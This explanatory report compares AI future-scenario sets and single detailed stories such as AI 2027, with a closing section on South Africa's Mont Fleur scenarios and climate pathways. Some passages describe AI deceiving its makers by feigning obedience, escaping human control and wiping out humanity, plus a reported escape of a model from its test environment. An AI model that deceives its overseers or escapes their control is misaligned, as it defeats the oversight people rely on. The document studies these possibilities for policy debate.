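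The filter for causes and consequences had political effects. The team classed job losses as a consequence of AI's abilities and left them out of the nine, whereas the British analysts thought them important enough to separate from adoption. The team also classed a public backlash, in which more than 70 percent of people in America, Europe and China want to stop AI progress, as a remote cause. Both choices are reasonable as analysis, but an organiser who wants unions or opponents of AI to join a debate may find that their main concern is part of the background.

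The consistency rules also reflect opinions. One rule excludes intense AI rivalry between the American and Chinese governments unless AI has begun to automate AI research, which eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments could spend heavily on a race because they expect such a breakthrough or want better weapons.

Another rule applies to futures without a treaty. If the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, no developer can be a year ahead of all its competitors. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, but taken literally, the rule also removes every such future in which a Chinese company leads by a year.

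The team's most debatable choice was to leave out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It explains that it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable, not because it thought such futures unlikely. This is a reasonable way to find dangers but a poor way to settle whether governments should restrict open models, because defenders of such models expect the future that the team left out. One ending, A Bright Winter, does have widely available AI and few disasters, but only because AI progress has stalled.

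Unlike the British scenarios, these stories include policy responses. In the ending called "Decentralised Mayhem", hackers use open models to attack businesses and local governments, and the United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of very large models. Including the ban makes the story more believable and lets readers argue about whether it came too late. It also makes the set less neutral as a test, because the story already contains one answer.

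Twenty experts from universities, civil society and governments commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence. The British analysts instead consulted people from Google DeepMind and IBM, as well as academics and policy researchers. Excluding companies protects a scenario set from lobbying but also gives AI developers an easy reason to reject it.

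### One axis or none

Hobbs and colleagues used the simplest structure. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how far AI's abilities advance by 2030, from almost no progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at mental tasks. They scored each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling physical objects. Each scenario has two variants in which the abilities develop differently. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, software advances much further than robots.

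A single axis is easy to understand and leaves policy questions open. A group could use these scenarios to agree on what AI might be able to do before arguing about jobs or treaties. But people who disagree mainly about who should control AI would learn little from them.

A single axis also gives the set an obvious middle, which readers may take as the best guess. The nine technical experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly did expect abilities that matched the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows or Progress Continues, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. This is a reason to tell readers what the experts said, as the paper does, instead of leaving them to guess from the order.

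The lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, was outdated by the time it was published. It assumes that AI's abilities level off soon after 2025. As an illustration, the paper estimates that in 2030 AI would succeed more than half the time on programming tasks that take a human expert up to four hours. By February 2026, when the paper appeared, the best models could already complete tasks of about 12 hours around half the time, according to the Government Office for Science.

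AI progress could still stall, but now only at a higher level. The British analysts avoided this problem by defining even their lowest capability score as AI substantially better than that of 2026. Their set will take longer to go out of date, but it has no scenario in which AI stops improving now, which someone who expects an immediate plateau would want to discuss.

Policy Horizons Canada built its scenarios around themes rather than such a scale: AI that is everywhere, AI companions, unreliable AI and automation. It illustrates them with comics, very short stories and imaginary documents. In one, a woman with good credit keeps failing to get a flat because landlords' software has marked her down for her brother's visits at night to look after her son. In another, an insurer writes to a customer in January 2035 about a refund for discriminatory premiums.

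These examples show ordinary people's problems more clearly than a score for adoption does. They also raise the possibility that institutions may rely heavily on AI that does not work well, which sets organised by speed tend to neglect. But the first three themes could easily all come true in one country at once, so the set is better for finding issues that a policy has overlooked than for testing the policy in contrasting futures.

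### Three economies and two groups of people

Anthropic released its scenarios in September 2026 with an interactive model of the American economy. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), the results depend on how capable AI is, how quickly businesses adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find new jobs. In the modest scenario, AI affects the economy about as much as the internet did. In the extreme scenario, output rises sharply, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new jobs.

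The interactive model partly solves the problem of offering only a few scenarios, because users who dislike all three can change the assumptions. But they can change only the assumptions the model includes. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out that the scenarios omit opposition to data centres, demands to pause AI development and catastrophic risks from AI.

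Workers' share of national income falls in all three scenarios. In the most dramatic one, Axios reports, it drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while the economy becomes about a third larger than it would be without AI. Workers as a group then earn about what they would have earned without AI, because 45 percent of the larger economy is about as much as 60 percent of the smaller one, and investors receive the entire gain. No scenario represents the view that AI will increase workers' share. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that not everyone accepts that growth will be as dramatic as some of the scenarios suggest.

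Anthropic did not say which scenario was most likely, but it surveyed nearly 11,000 people about what they expected. According to NPR, they predicted, on average, a significant boost to productivity and growth along with substantial disruption. This fits the middle scenario best. The match might reassure people that the set is balanced, but it might also make the middle scenario look like the forecast.

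What counts as the middle also depends on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff.

| Expectation or experience | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
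| With AI, a work task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The first row covers all adults, the second covers workers, and the third covers people who use AI at work. A scenario set centred on the expectations of people who build AI would seem extreme to most of the public, and those builders may find a set too cautious if the public considers it balanced.

The survey also offers some support for making AI's abilities the main axis. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. The two groups disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about what would follow for jobs. Scenarios that vary capability would therefore address their main disagreement. They may not do so in a dispute between a union and an employers' association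 that expect the same technology but want different laws.

### Similar sets, overlapping authors

All five sets have between three and five main scenarios, as do others. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses AI's advancement with the development of workers' skills. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, which covers the G7 economies, has one scenario with flat AI progress, one in which the United States leads, one in which several powers lead and one with AGI.

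Two of these sets contain more scenarios than their headline numbers suggest, because their main scenarios have variants or different endings. The Centre for Future Generations wrote ten stories, counting every ending, which is about as many as its team had expected readers to manage. Hobbs and colleagues describe twelve futures, counting variants.

Speed of progress, or how capable AI becomes by a certain date, is the most common axis. Of the sets described here, only the Canadian one doesn't use it. The axis is popular because researchers can measure progress with tests, most other effects depend on it, and experts disagree about how fast it will be.

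This agreement among publishers is weaker evidence of good design than it seems, because they did not work independently. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, also advised the British team and the Centre for Future Generations. Anton Korinek, an economist who co-wrote the study of Anthropic's staff, advised the British team too. The British and OECD reports describe the robots in their fastest scenarios in nearly the same words. The Centre for Future Generations took the first British set as confirmation of its own method.

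### The positions that are missing

None of the British analysts' scenarios describes a future in which AI becomes extremely capable but businesses and public services adopt it slowly. The analysts acknowledge that this could happen, but they generally assumed that better AI would lead to more use. Yet Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that he expects AI to get "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly.

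The sets also tend to tie rapid progress to a single outcome. In the British set, it comes with AI that escapes human control, so someone who read only that set might conclude that rapid progress means losing control. Anthropic's extreme scenario has explosive growth but no catastrophe, and someone who read only that set might think the main danger is unemployment. People debating whether to slow AI down need to consider both possibilities.

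Powerful open models also lead to serious misuse in two of the most detailed sets. The only British scenario with the highest score for access scores 2 for security, and the Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out a scenario in which such models are harmless. The sets agree because of how their writers selected scenarios, and neither presents the link between open models and misuse as a research finding. A campaigner would be wrong to cite both as independent evidence of it.

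The five sets only partly cover the views of people who want to stop or pause AI. The Centre for Future Generations has an ending called Unstable Pause, and Hobbs and colleagues mention public caution and policy as possible reasons for a stall. In the British set, protesters discourage some uses of AI but never win a law, because British policy is outside the set's scope. None of the five has a main scenario that examines what a country gains and gives up after its voters force a lasting halt.

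A set cannot include every position. Adding slow adoption, controlled take-off, safe open models and a lasting halt to the British set would bring it to nine scenarios, with 36 pairs to compare instead of ten. An easier remedy is to list the futures that the writers considered and left out, with the reason for each. The Centre for Future Generations did this for harmless open models, so defenders of open models have something specific to challenge.

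## Single detailed stories and branching stories in the AI debate

Some writers publish one long story, with dates, organisations and a plot, instead of a set of short scenarios. A few of these stories split into two endings. Stories of both kinds cover much less of the range of plausible futures than a set does. Their defenders accept this because a writer who has to explain what happens month by month can't hide weak reasoning behind general phrases.

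### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates AI research in 2027 and soon has AI far more capable than any person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the story. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the nonprofit's text to make it more engaging.

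The team wrote the story in chronological order, period by period, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people.

Working forwards ties each event to the one before it, which a table of combinations can't do. But choosing the most likely next event each time does not always produce the most likely story. Suppose treaty talks have a 60 percent chance of failing, after which five outcomes are equally likely, and a 40 percent chance of succeeding, after which only one outcome is plausible. A writer who picks the most likely event at each step will choose failure and then one of the five outcomes. That story has a 12 percent chance of coming true, compared with 40 percent for the story in which the talks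 succeed.

The team first wrote the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain continues with AI that only pretends to be obedient. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the AI builds up a robot industry and then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its computing power and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The company switches to AI whose written reasoning people can follow, which lets them catch misalignment. The team added this ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and found it harder to write.

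A shared beginning should make the endings easy to compare, because readers can trace the difference back to the split. In this story, though, a good outcome requires both slowing down and a technical repair that works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher's commentary from MIRI, describes only the race ending as realistic and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If the researcher is right, readers who compare the endings will give the decision to slow down too much credit. Shell's planners used "three miracles" to discredit a future they thought impossible, whereas Kokotajlo's team was trying to make a hopeful one believable.

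The two endings also share most of the assumptions that people dispute, including very rapid progress, a race with China and one leading company. Neither includes a future in which AI progress stalls.

### The year in the title

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm forecast that AGI would arrive that year. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later. The medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. They had stated in a footnote from the start that their medians were later than the story's date.

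The most likely year for AGI to arrive and the median year can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and 10 percent in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2027. If a scenario's title names the most likely year, a footnote can't easily correct the impression this gives, because some people see the title without ever opening the document.

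Forecasts also change faster than anyone can rewrite a 50-page story. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Kokotajlo said his median forecast was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when they published. It rose to 2030 in late 2025 and then fell back to about 2028. A set with slow, medium and fast scenarios could have covered these changes without revision.

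### Stories about what should happen

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the group's next story, announced on 9 July, is a normative scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies must do all new AI research in data centres that publish what they are doing and admit foreign inspectors. If the agreement collapses, either government can destroy the new data centres, so neither can use them to race ahead.

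AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but the authors do intend its consequences as predictions, assuming that governments adopt the plan. Readers may confuse the recommendation with the predictions. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s under Plan A. A trade unionist could easily mistake this for a goal, when the authors mean it as a side effect.

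The comparison covers Plan A and four other plans. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Plan C slows them slightly while keeping them ahead of China, and Plan B also holds China back, with measures that range from export controls to sabotage. Plan S shuts development down. The five plans resemble a scenario set, but they vary the policy and keep the background fixed, and only Plan A gets a full story. Readers therefore see in detail how problems are handled under Plan A but learn much less about the others. Kokotajlo helps by assigning probabilities to the plans. According to Lawfare, by August 2026 he gave Plan A an 18 percent chance and Plan D 20 percent.

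The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, published two hopeful stories under the name AI Pathways. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little autonomy. In the d/acc pathway, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology from the bottom up and focus on protecting against threats. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both stories after interviewing experts, and the institute invited the public to forecast milestones from each.

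The two pathways describe futures that people often mention but seldom work out in detail, and neither depends on a company winning a race. They contrast less than they seem to, because one is mostly about how autonomous AI is and the other about who develops it, and a country could follow both. Neither is meant to show what happens if things go badly, so a debate that used only these two would leave out bad outcomes, the opposite of the gap left by using only *AI 2027*.

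### Testing a policy by writing its story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. This use of stories doesn't depend on predicting the future. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interest. If no plausible story can be written, that is a strong reason to doubt the policy.

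The group's example places a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause in the middle of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using an AI system called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of Agent-4, or stop and give up its lead. The prospect of a lawsuit does little to change that choice, and courts might no longer exist after a loss of control.

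The group concedes that liability could work if the main danger is misuse by criminals, because courts would still exist to make companies pay, and that a modest law can be worth passing even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. The example therefore shows that liability fails in one story. A committee would learn more by testing the same law against several stories and noting where it works, which is how to tell whether a policy is robust. The group itself recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds.

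Passing the test proves little, since an author can choose convenient events. The group compares a policy's story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the builder the contract. It also suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the expected future to make the policy useful.

The method did change the group's own plan. While drafting Plan A, the authors wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it. But a month after publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thought serious American regulation would probably have to come first. The authors had not seen this in a year of work on the story, although critics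 did have a definite sequence to question because of it.

The question about self-interest has a weakness too. One reader of the proposal objected that leaders sometimes act from ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. A story in which every government behaves sensibly may therefore be less realistic than one in which some do not.

### Making critics name the step they reject

When a story lists its steps, critics should say which ones they doubt. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited criticism of *AI 2027* and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In one of the more specific responses, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI researcher rejects the premise that one company leads and the rest are at least three months behind. He thinks the leading laboratories are much closer than that, partly because researchers take ideas with them when they change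 jobs. A reader who agrees can rewrite the story with several leaders and see which later events still follow.

Sceptics can also make predictions that readers will be able to check. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models have reached a plateau, but also that AI will beat many video games it has never played.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was equally precise in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI research without needing more chips or more real data. He gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent. These estimates are much more useful to legislators than a report that one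 expert was optimistic and the other worried, because legislators can ask what evidence would change either estimate.

Dates and numbers also let people grade a story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They revised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. They had predicted that the best model would score 85 percent on a test of programming skill by mid-2025, and it scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest revenue scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

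One of the grades depends on which version of a graph is used, because the group's original graph of how long a programming task AI could complete contained an error. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace on a corrected one. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* accuses the story of an "illusion of rigor", and the error is some evidence for this. However, critics could find the error only because the team had published numbers.

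The accuracy of the story's predictions for 2025 is weak evidence about its most disputed part. A correct revenue forecast does not show that advanced AI will deceive its makers, or that slowing down would let them repair it.

A short scenario can also be detailed. Two pages can contain five dated steps and a reason for each, and a critic can reject any one of them. Much of the rest of *AI 2027* adds vividness and answers technical questions, which a legislator may not need. Specific claims also helped readers criticize the Foresight Institute's pathways. One reader accepted the general aim of local energy systems but objected that batteries were still far too expensive for storing several days' power.

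### Ten plausible steps

A chain of believable steps can make an unlikely story, as the earlier example of ten steps at 80 percent each showed. If *pᵢ* is the chance of step *i*, given that all the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole story is

*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*.

The table shows how quickly the product falls.

| Steps in the story | Each step 80% likely | Each step 90% likely | Each step 95% likely |
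|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

A ten-step story has an even chance of coming true only if its steps have an average probability of about 93 percent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and few people would give each of them a probability that high.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He grants that events could follow the story but thinks it vastly more likely that they won't. He complains that *AI 2027* describes no other scenarios and gives no likelihoods for any, and he points out that people judge probability badly when a story is concrete and vivid. The slowdown ending only partly addresses the first complaint, because it shares so much with the race ending.

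Defenders reply that a story's outcome can happen even if the whole story doesn't come true. Suppose the disaster at the end of a ten-step story depends on only three of the steps. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening, the disaster has a 51 percent chance, while the full story has an 11 percent chance. A story about losing control of AI may include a particular theft, election or company merger that makes no difference to the outcome.

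Multiplying can also give the wrong answer if the 80 percent figures ignore what has already happened. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI research is easy to automate and each of the ten steps has a 98 percent chance. In the other, it is hard and each has a 62 percent chance. Each step is then 80 percent likely on average, but all ten happen with a probability of

½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 41 percent.

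The early steps are evidence about which world we are in, so anyone who sees them happen should raise the probability of the later ones. If each 80 percent figure already assumes that the earlier steps happened, 11 percent is the correct probability for the whole sequence.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a detailed story as a forecast, but a weak reason to dismiss its outcome. To let readers judge the outcome separately from the story, writers need to mark which steps it depends on. The AI Futures Project admits that stories don't show which details matter or how confident their authors are, because nobody wants to read that something happens "with 38% probability". The group recommends footnotes and supplements, but a minister who has only ten minutes to read will not open them.

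Dates need the same treatment. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, calls the timeline a minor flaw and asks whether readers would feel much better if the story took 20 years longer. Someone who fears extinction might not, but the date matters a great deal to a legislature, because 20 more years would give it time to test milder laws before choosing anything as drastic as Plan A.

### Options that drop out

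Detail can also limit the policies people think of. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts: MIRI's warning about extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute focused on present harms to marginalised people. It finds that each text presents the future as nearly fixed unless society adopts the remedy proposed in that text. In MIRI's text, for example, governments either gain the power to switch off AI development worldwide or lose everything.

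Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such accounts narrow the range of policies that governments consider, and they find similar assumptions in laws and strategies from several countries. But they did not study *AI 2027* or trace how the ideas reached policymakers. A government might treat AI progress as inevitable without having read any of these texts. Their study makes it reasonable to suspect that these accounts narrow the range of policies considered, but only interviews or experiments could show that a story caused the narrowing.

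Kokotajlo acknowledged to Lawfare that the AI Futures Project's five plans leave out the option of slowing down unilaterally and hoping that China follows. A reader of the launch announcement asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, since popular anger at them could make this an attractive election promise. Both options are at least as easy to imagine as building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which Kokotajlo offers as a crude way to let each side seize the other's.

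In the same interview, Kokotajlo described a broader criticism from Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, who argued that by writing so much about a race with China, the group may strengthen the belief that there is a race America could win. Kokotajlo replied that officials in Washington already think in those terms and that the group wanted to address them on those terms, but he said Ngo might be right. In a persuasive story, a premise that makes an audience listen can also rule out the policies its writers prefer.

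Defenders of the single detailed story offer more stories as the remedy. The AI Futures Project wants to write many, with different starting conditions and branches, and welcomes competing stories from others. But this helps only if the same people read several, and few officials will read three 50-page stories. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* warns that policymakers who bet heavily on one outcome will be unprepared for the others. It used the centre's five scenarios to identify twenty policy options for Europe.

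### Readers in Washington, Brussels and the markets

Single stories have reached important people. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* and that it drew attention from AI researchers and the media. A month after *AI 2027* was published, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

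An interviewer later asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some people who favour a pause saw this as a failure of the story, while others were pleased that a vice president would discuss the idea at all. His answer doesn't show whether the story changed his mind, since American officials had worried about competition with China for years.

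News reports can also simplify a branching story. Semafor's summary of *AI 2027* says humanity doesn't survive if AI progress continues unchecked, but leaves out the second ending. In the same article, Semafor says Plan A "reads a bit like a fairy tale" and asks whether an optimistic message would sell better. Kokotajlo answered that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion.

Rival authors have copied the form. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, follows Caroline, a fictional European official, as the European Union becomes dependent on American and Chinese AI and then breaks apart. An epilogue set in 2034 explains what could have prevented this. Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that the team published the 18,000-word story on 11 June 2026. Like the *AI 2027* team, they brought in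 a professional writer. Tom Chivers turned what *Europe 2031* calls a "dry scenario" into an engaging story.

Before Daan Juijn chose a single story, he co-wrote the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). That team had informally consulted existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. The five scenarios were meant to inform decisions under uncertainty, while the later story was meant to warn Europe, so his change of design doesn't show that the set failed.

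ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026) reports that the scenario caused controversy among EU policymakers. It also notes that the story appeared a day before the Trump administration decided to block Anthropic's model Fable, so some of the interest may have come from the news. Schaefer's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026) retells a scene in which Washington threatens to cut off Europe's computing power unless the United States gains control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Such a threat is easier to imagine when an American decision about an AI model is in the headlines.

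Attention to a story can also help people who oppose its aims. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* argues that American lobbyists already use the weakness of European technology to push for deregulation. The story is meant to build support for ambitious public investment, but a reader convinced that Europe is falling behind might conclude that it should repeal its AI laws instead.

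In February 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents replace well-paid office workers by 2028, consumer spending collapses and American unemployment passes 10 percent. Millions of people saw it, and shares in large technology and financial companies reportedly fell in response. Economic journalists attacked its reasoning. The fall is evidence that the scenario had influence, but traders may sell because they expect others to panic, even if they don't find the scenario convincing themselves.

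The order of events also does not show what caused them. After the group published Plan A, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. But there had also been alarming news in July 2026, including the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment. That incident could explain the petition even if Plan A had no influence.

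The evidence in all these cases is about readership, publicity or reactions, and the persuasion experiments give reason to doubt that a vivid story reliably changes support for particular laws. If deliberation improved, officials might consider an option they had previously ignored, or opponents might describe each other's position more accurately. Readership figures don't measure such changes, and no one seems to have looked for them among readers of *AI 2027*.

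The conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo comes closer. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed more than he anticipated. They still disagreed about the software-only singularity, but both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it might later need a treaty. However, both are AI researchers used to arguing about probabilities, so they might have reached the same agreement without any story.

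## What happened when opposing parties used scenario sets

Erdil and Kokotajlo spoke for themselves and did not have to defend the conversation to a party, a union or an employer. People with much more at stake have also used scenario sets. South Africans wrote one while negotiating the end of apartheid, and climate scientists spent years disputing what a single scenario in another set meant. The two AI cases, a British consultation with 32 members of the public and a series of American crisis games, are smaller. None of the four was an experiment, and most of the record comes from the organisers in every case except the climate one.

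### South Africa's four stories

In February 1990, Nelson Mandela left prison and the African National Congress (ANC) became legal again. In April 1994, South Africans of all races voted together for the first time. In between, parties, unions and companies set up dozens of forums on subjects such as housing, education and the constitution. In mid-1991, the economist Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape was asked to organise another conference on the economy, and decided to try scenarios instead.

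Le Roux and the political scientist Vincent Maphai consulted the ANC and a rival liberation movement, the Pan Africanist Congress, and recruited a team of 22. The team met for three workshops of three days each at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Cape Town, between September 1991 and March 1992. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at Shell, led the discussions. The main record is Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), which reprints the team's text with an introduction that Kahane added after the election.

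Kahane's introduction describes the team's members as coming from across the ideological spectrum, while the original text calls them a left-of-centre group. Both descriptions have some truth. Tito Mboweni of the ANC worked alongside Johann Liebenberg of the Chamber of Mines, which represented the mining companies. But the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the ANC, had nobody on the team, and Kahane thought this weakened the project.

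The team began with 30 possible stories, including a revolution, a right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. It tested them for plausibility and consistency, which left nine, and then reduced those to four. Members had to argue from facts, whatever outcome they wanted. A story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa failed because the other members did not find it believable. One ANC member proposed "The Chilean Option", in which a repressive government produces economic growth. Kahane says this story started an important discussion that would have had no place in an ordinary left-wing party debate.

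Three questions, asked in order, separate the four final scenarios.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the negotiations produce a settlement? | Ostrich: an unrepresentative government refuses to face reality |
| Is the transition rapid and decisive? | Lame Duck: a weak coalition tries to satisfy everyone and satisfies nobody |
| Are the new government's policies sustainable? | Icarus: a popular government spends too much and the economy crashes |

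If all three answers are yes, the result is Flight of the Flamingos, in which the economy and democracy grow together and everyone's lives slowly improve.

Each yes/no question after the first arises only if the answer to the one before was yes, so the three questions produce four outcomes instead of eight, and a listener can reconstruct the whole set from them. The drawback is that the structure contains an argument. Every "no" leads to failure, so the only route to success is three yeses. The set leaves out a slow transition that ends in sound economic policy, although the governing National Party wanted power-sharing with vetoes and many business people preferred a long transition. The team called its scenarios possible futures, not blueprints, but it also concluded that a decisive settlement was imperative.

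Ostrich shows that the team could look beyond what seemed likely at the time. In March 1992, white voters overwhelmingly backed negotiations in a referendum, and most observers expected an interim government within months. Ten days later, the team wrote a story in which foreign governments responded to the vote by becoming more tolerant of the white government, which then hardened its position until the talks broke down. By publication, the team could point to similar events since May. A team that had kept only the outcomes expected that week would have dropped the story, though one success does not prove that the method predicts well.

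### How the stories spread

A national newspaper carried the scenarios as a 14-page insert in mid-1992. The team also made a 30-minute video with cartoons and presented the set to more than 50 groups, including the leaders of both liberation movements, the National Party, trade unions and large companies. The University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992) announced a press launch at Johannesburg's airport for 27 August.

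The scenario names spread further than the documents. Kahane reports that a preacher urged a congregation to be Flamingos and that a caller to a rural radio programme worried about Lame Duck. President F. W. de Klerk, after hearing about the team's work, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich." Fifteen years later, the Mail & Guardian retold all four stories in an article about Zimbabwe. This is good evidence that the set gave people a shared vocabulary, which was one of its aims. De Klerk's remark shows that he understood the accusation, but it isn't evidence that he changed his position.

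The larger claim is that the scenarios influenced economic policy. In Icarus, the government tries to reduce poverty quickly with money it does not have. The left found this warning hard to dismiss because several of its most influential economists had helped to write it. The government elected in 1994 was fiscally cautious, which Kahane calls one of the important surprises of the period. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, lists Trevor Manuel as well as Mboweni among the team's members, and credits Flamingos with foreseeing the prudence of the Mandela and Mbeki years "with some accuracy". Manuel became finance minister in 1996 and Mboweni took over the central bank in 1999, so both were later in a position to help prevent the outcome described in Icarus.

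That is suggestive, but le Roux had looked for people who were likely to matter, and some of them would have reached high office without Mont Fleur. They may also have worried about overspending before they joined the project. Thought Leader, a South African blog site, notes in its account of the project that the ANC's economic policy was changing. The party may have learned from the scenarios, or it may already have been moving in that direction. The government also took over a stagnant economy with few willing investors, which was a more pressing reason for caution than the Icarus scenario.

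Mont Fleur was one of several scenario sets that South African politicians heard within a few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one set. According to *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, the mining company Anglo American commissioned Clem Sunter, one of its executives, to prepare scenarios in the early 1980s. His "High Road" and "Low Road" drew an enormous public response from 1986, and he presented them to ANC leaders before the settlement. The companies Nedcor, Old Mutual and Sanlam sponsored further sets in the early 1990s.

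The later accounts add less evidence than their number suggests. Thought Leader describes the four scenarios in almost exactly Kahane's words, and Reos Partners, the consultancy he co-founded, has republished his introduction. Stronger evidence would be a record of what Manuel and Mboweni thought about public spending before September 1991, compared with the views of ANC economists who were never on the team.

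Kahane's claims about Mont Fleur are more modest than some retellings. He says that it did not resolve the crisis, that its members did not agree on a concrete solution, and that it contributed to a common understanding along with the other forums. He also claims that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks in light of the scenarios, but he does not name the party.

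### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Opponents in the climate debate had no workshop where they could agree on what each scenario meant. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, researchers used four pathways for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5) is roughly how much extra heat the gases trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. The pathways had no assigned probabilities, an omission Schneider had objected to in the panel's earlier scenarios in 2001.

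RCP8.5 was the highest of the RCP scenarios. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, its developers built it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual". Accounts of its purpose still differ. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* describes it both as the worst case, with warming of 5 degrees Celsius, and as a "business as usual" world with little or no climate policy.

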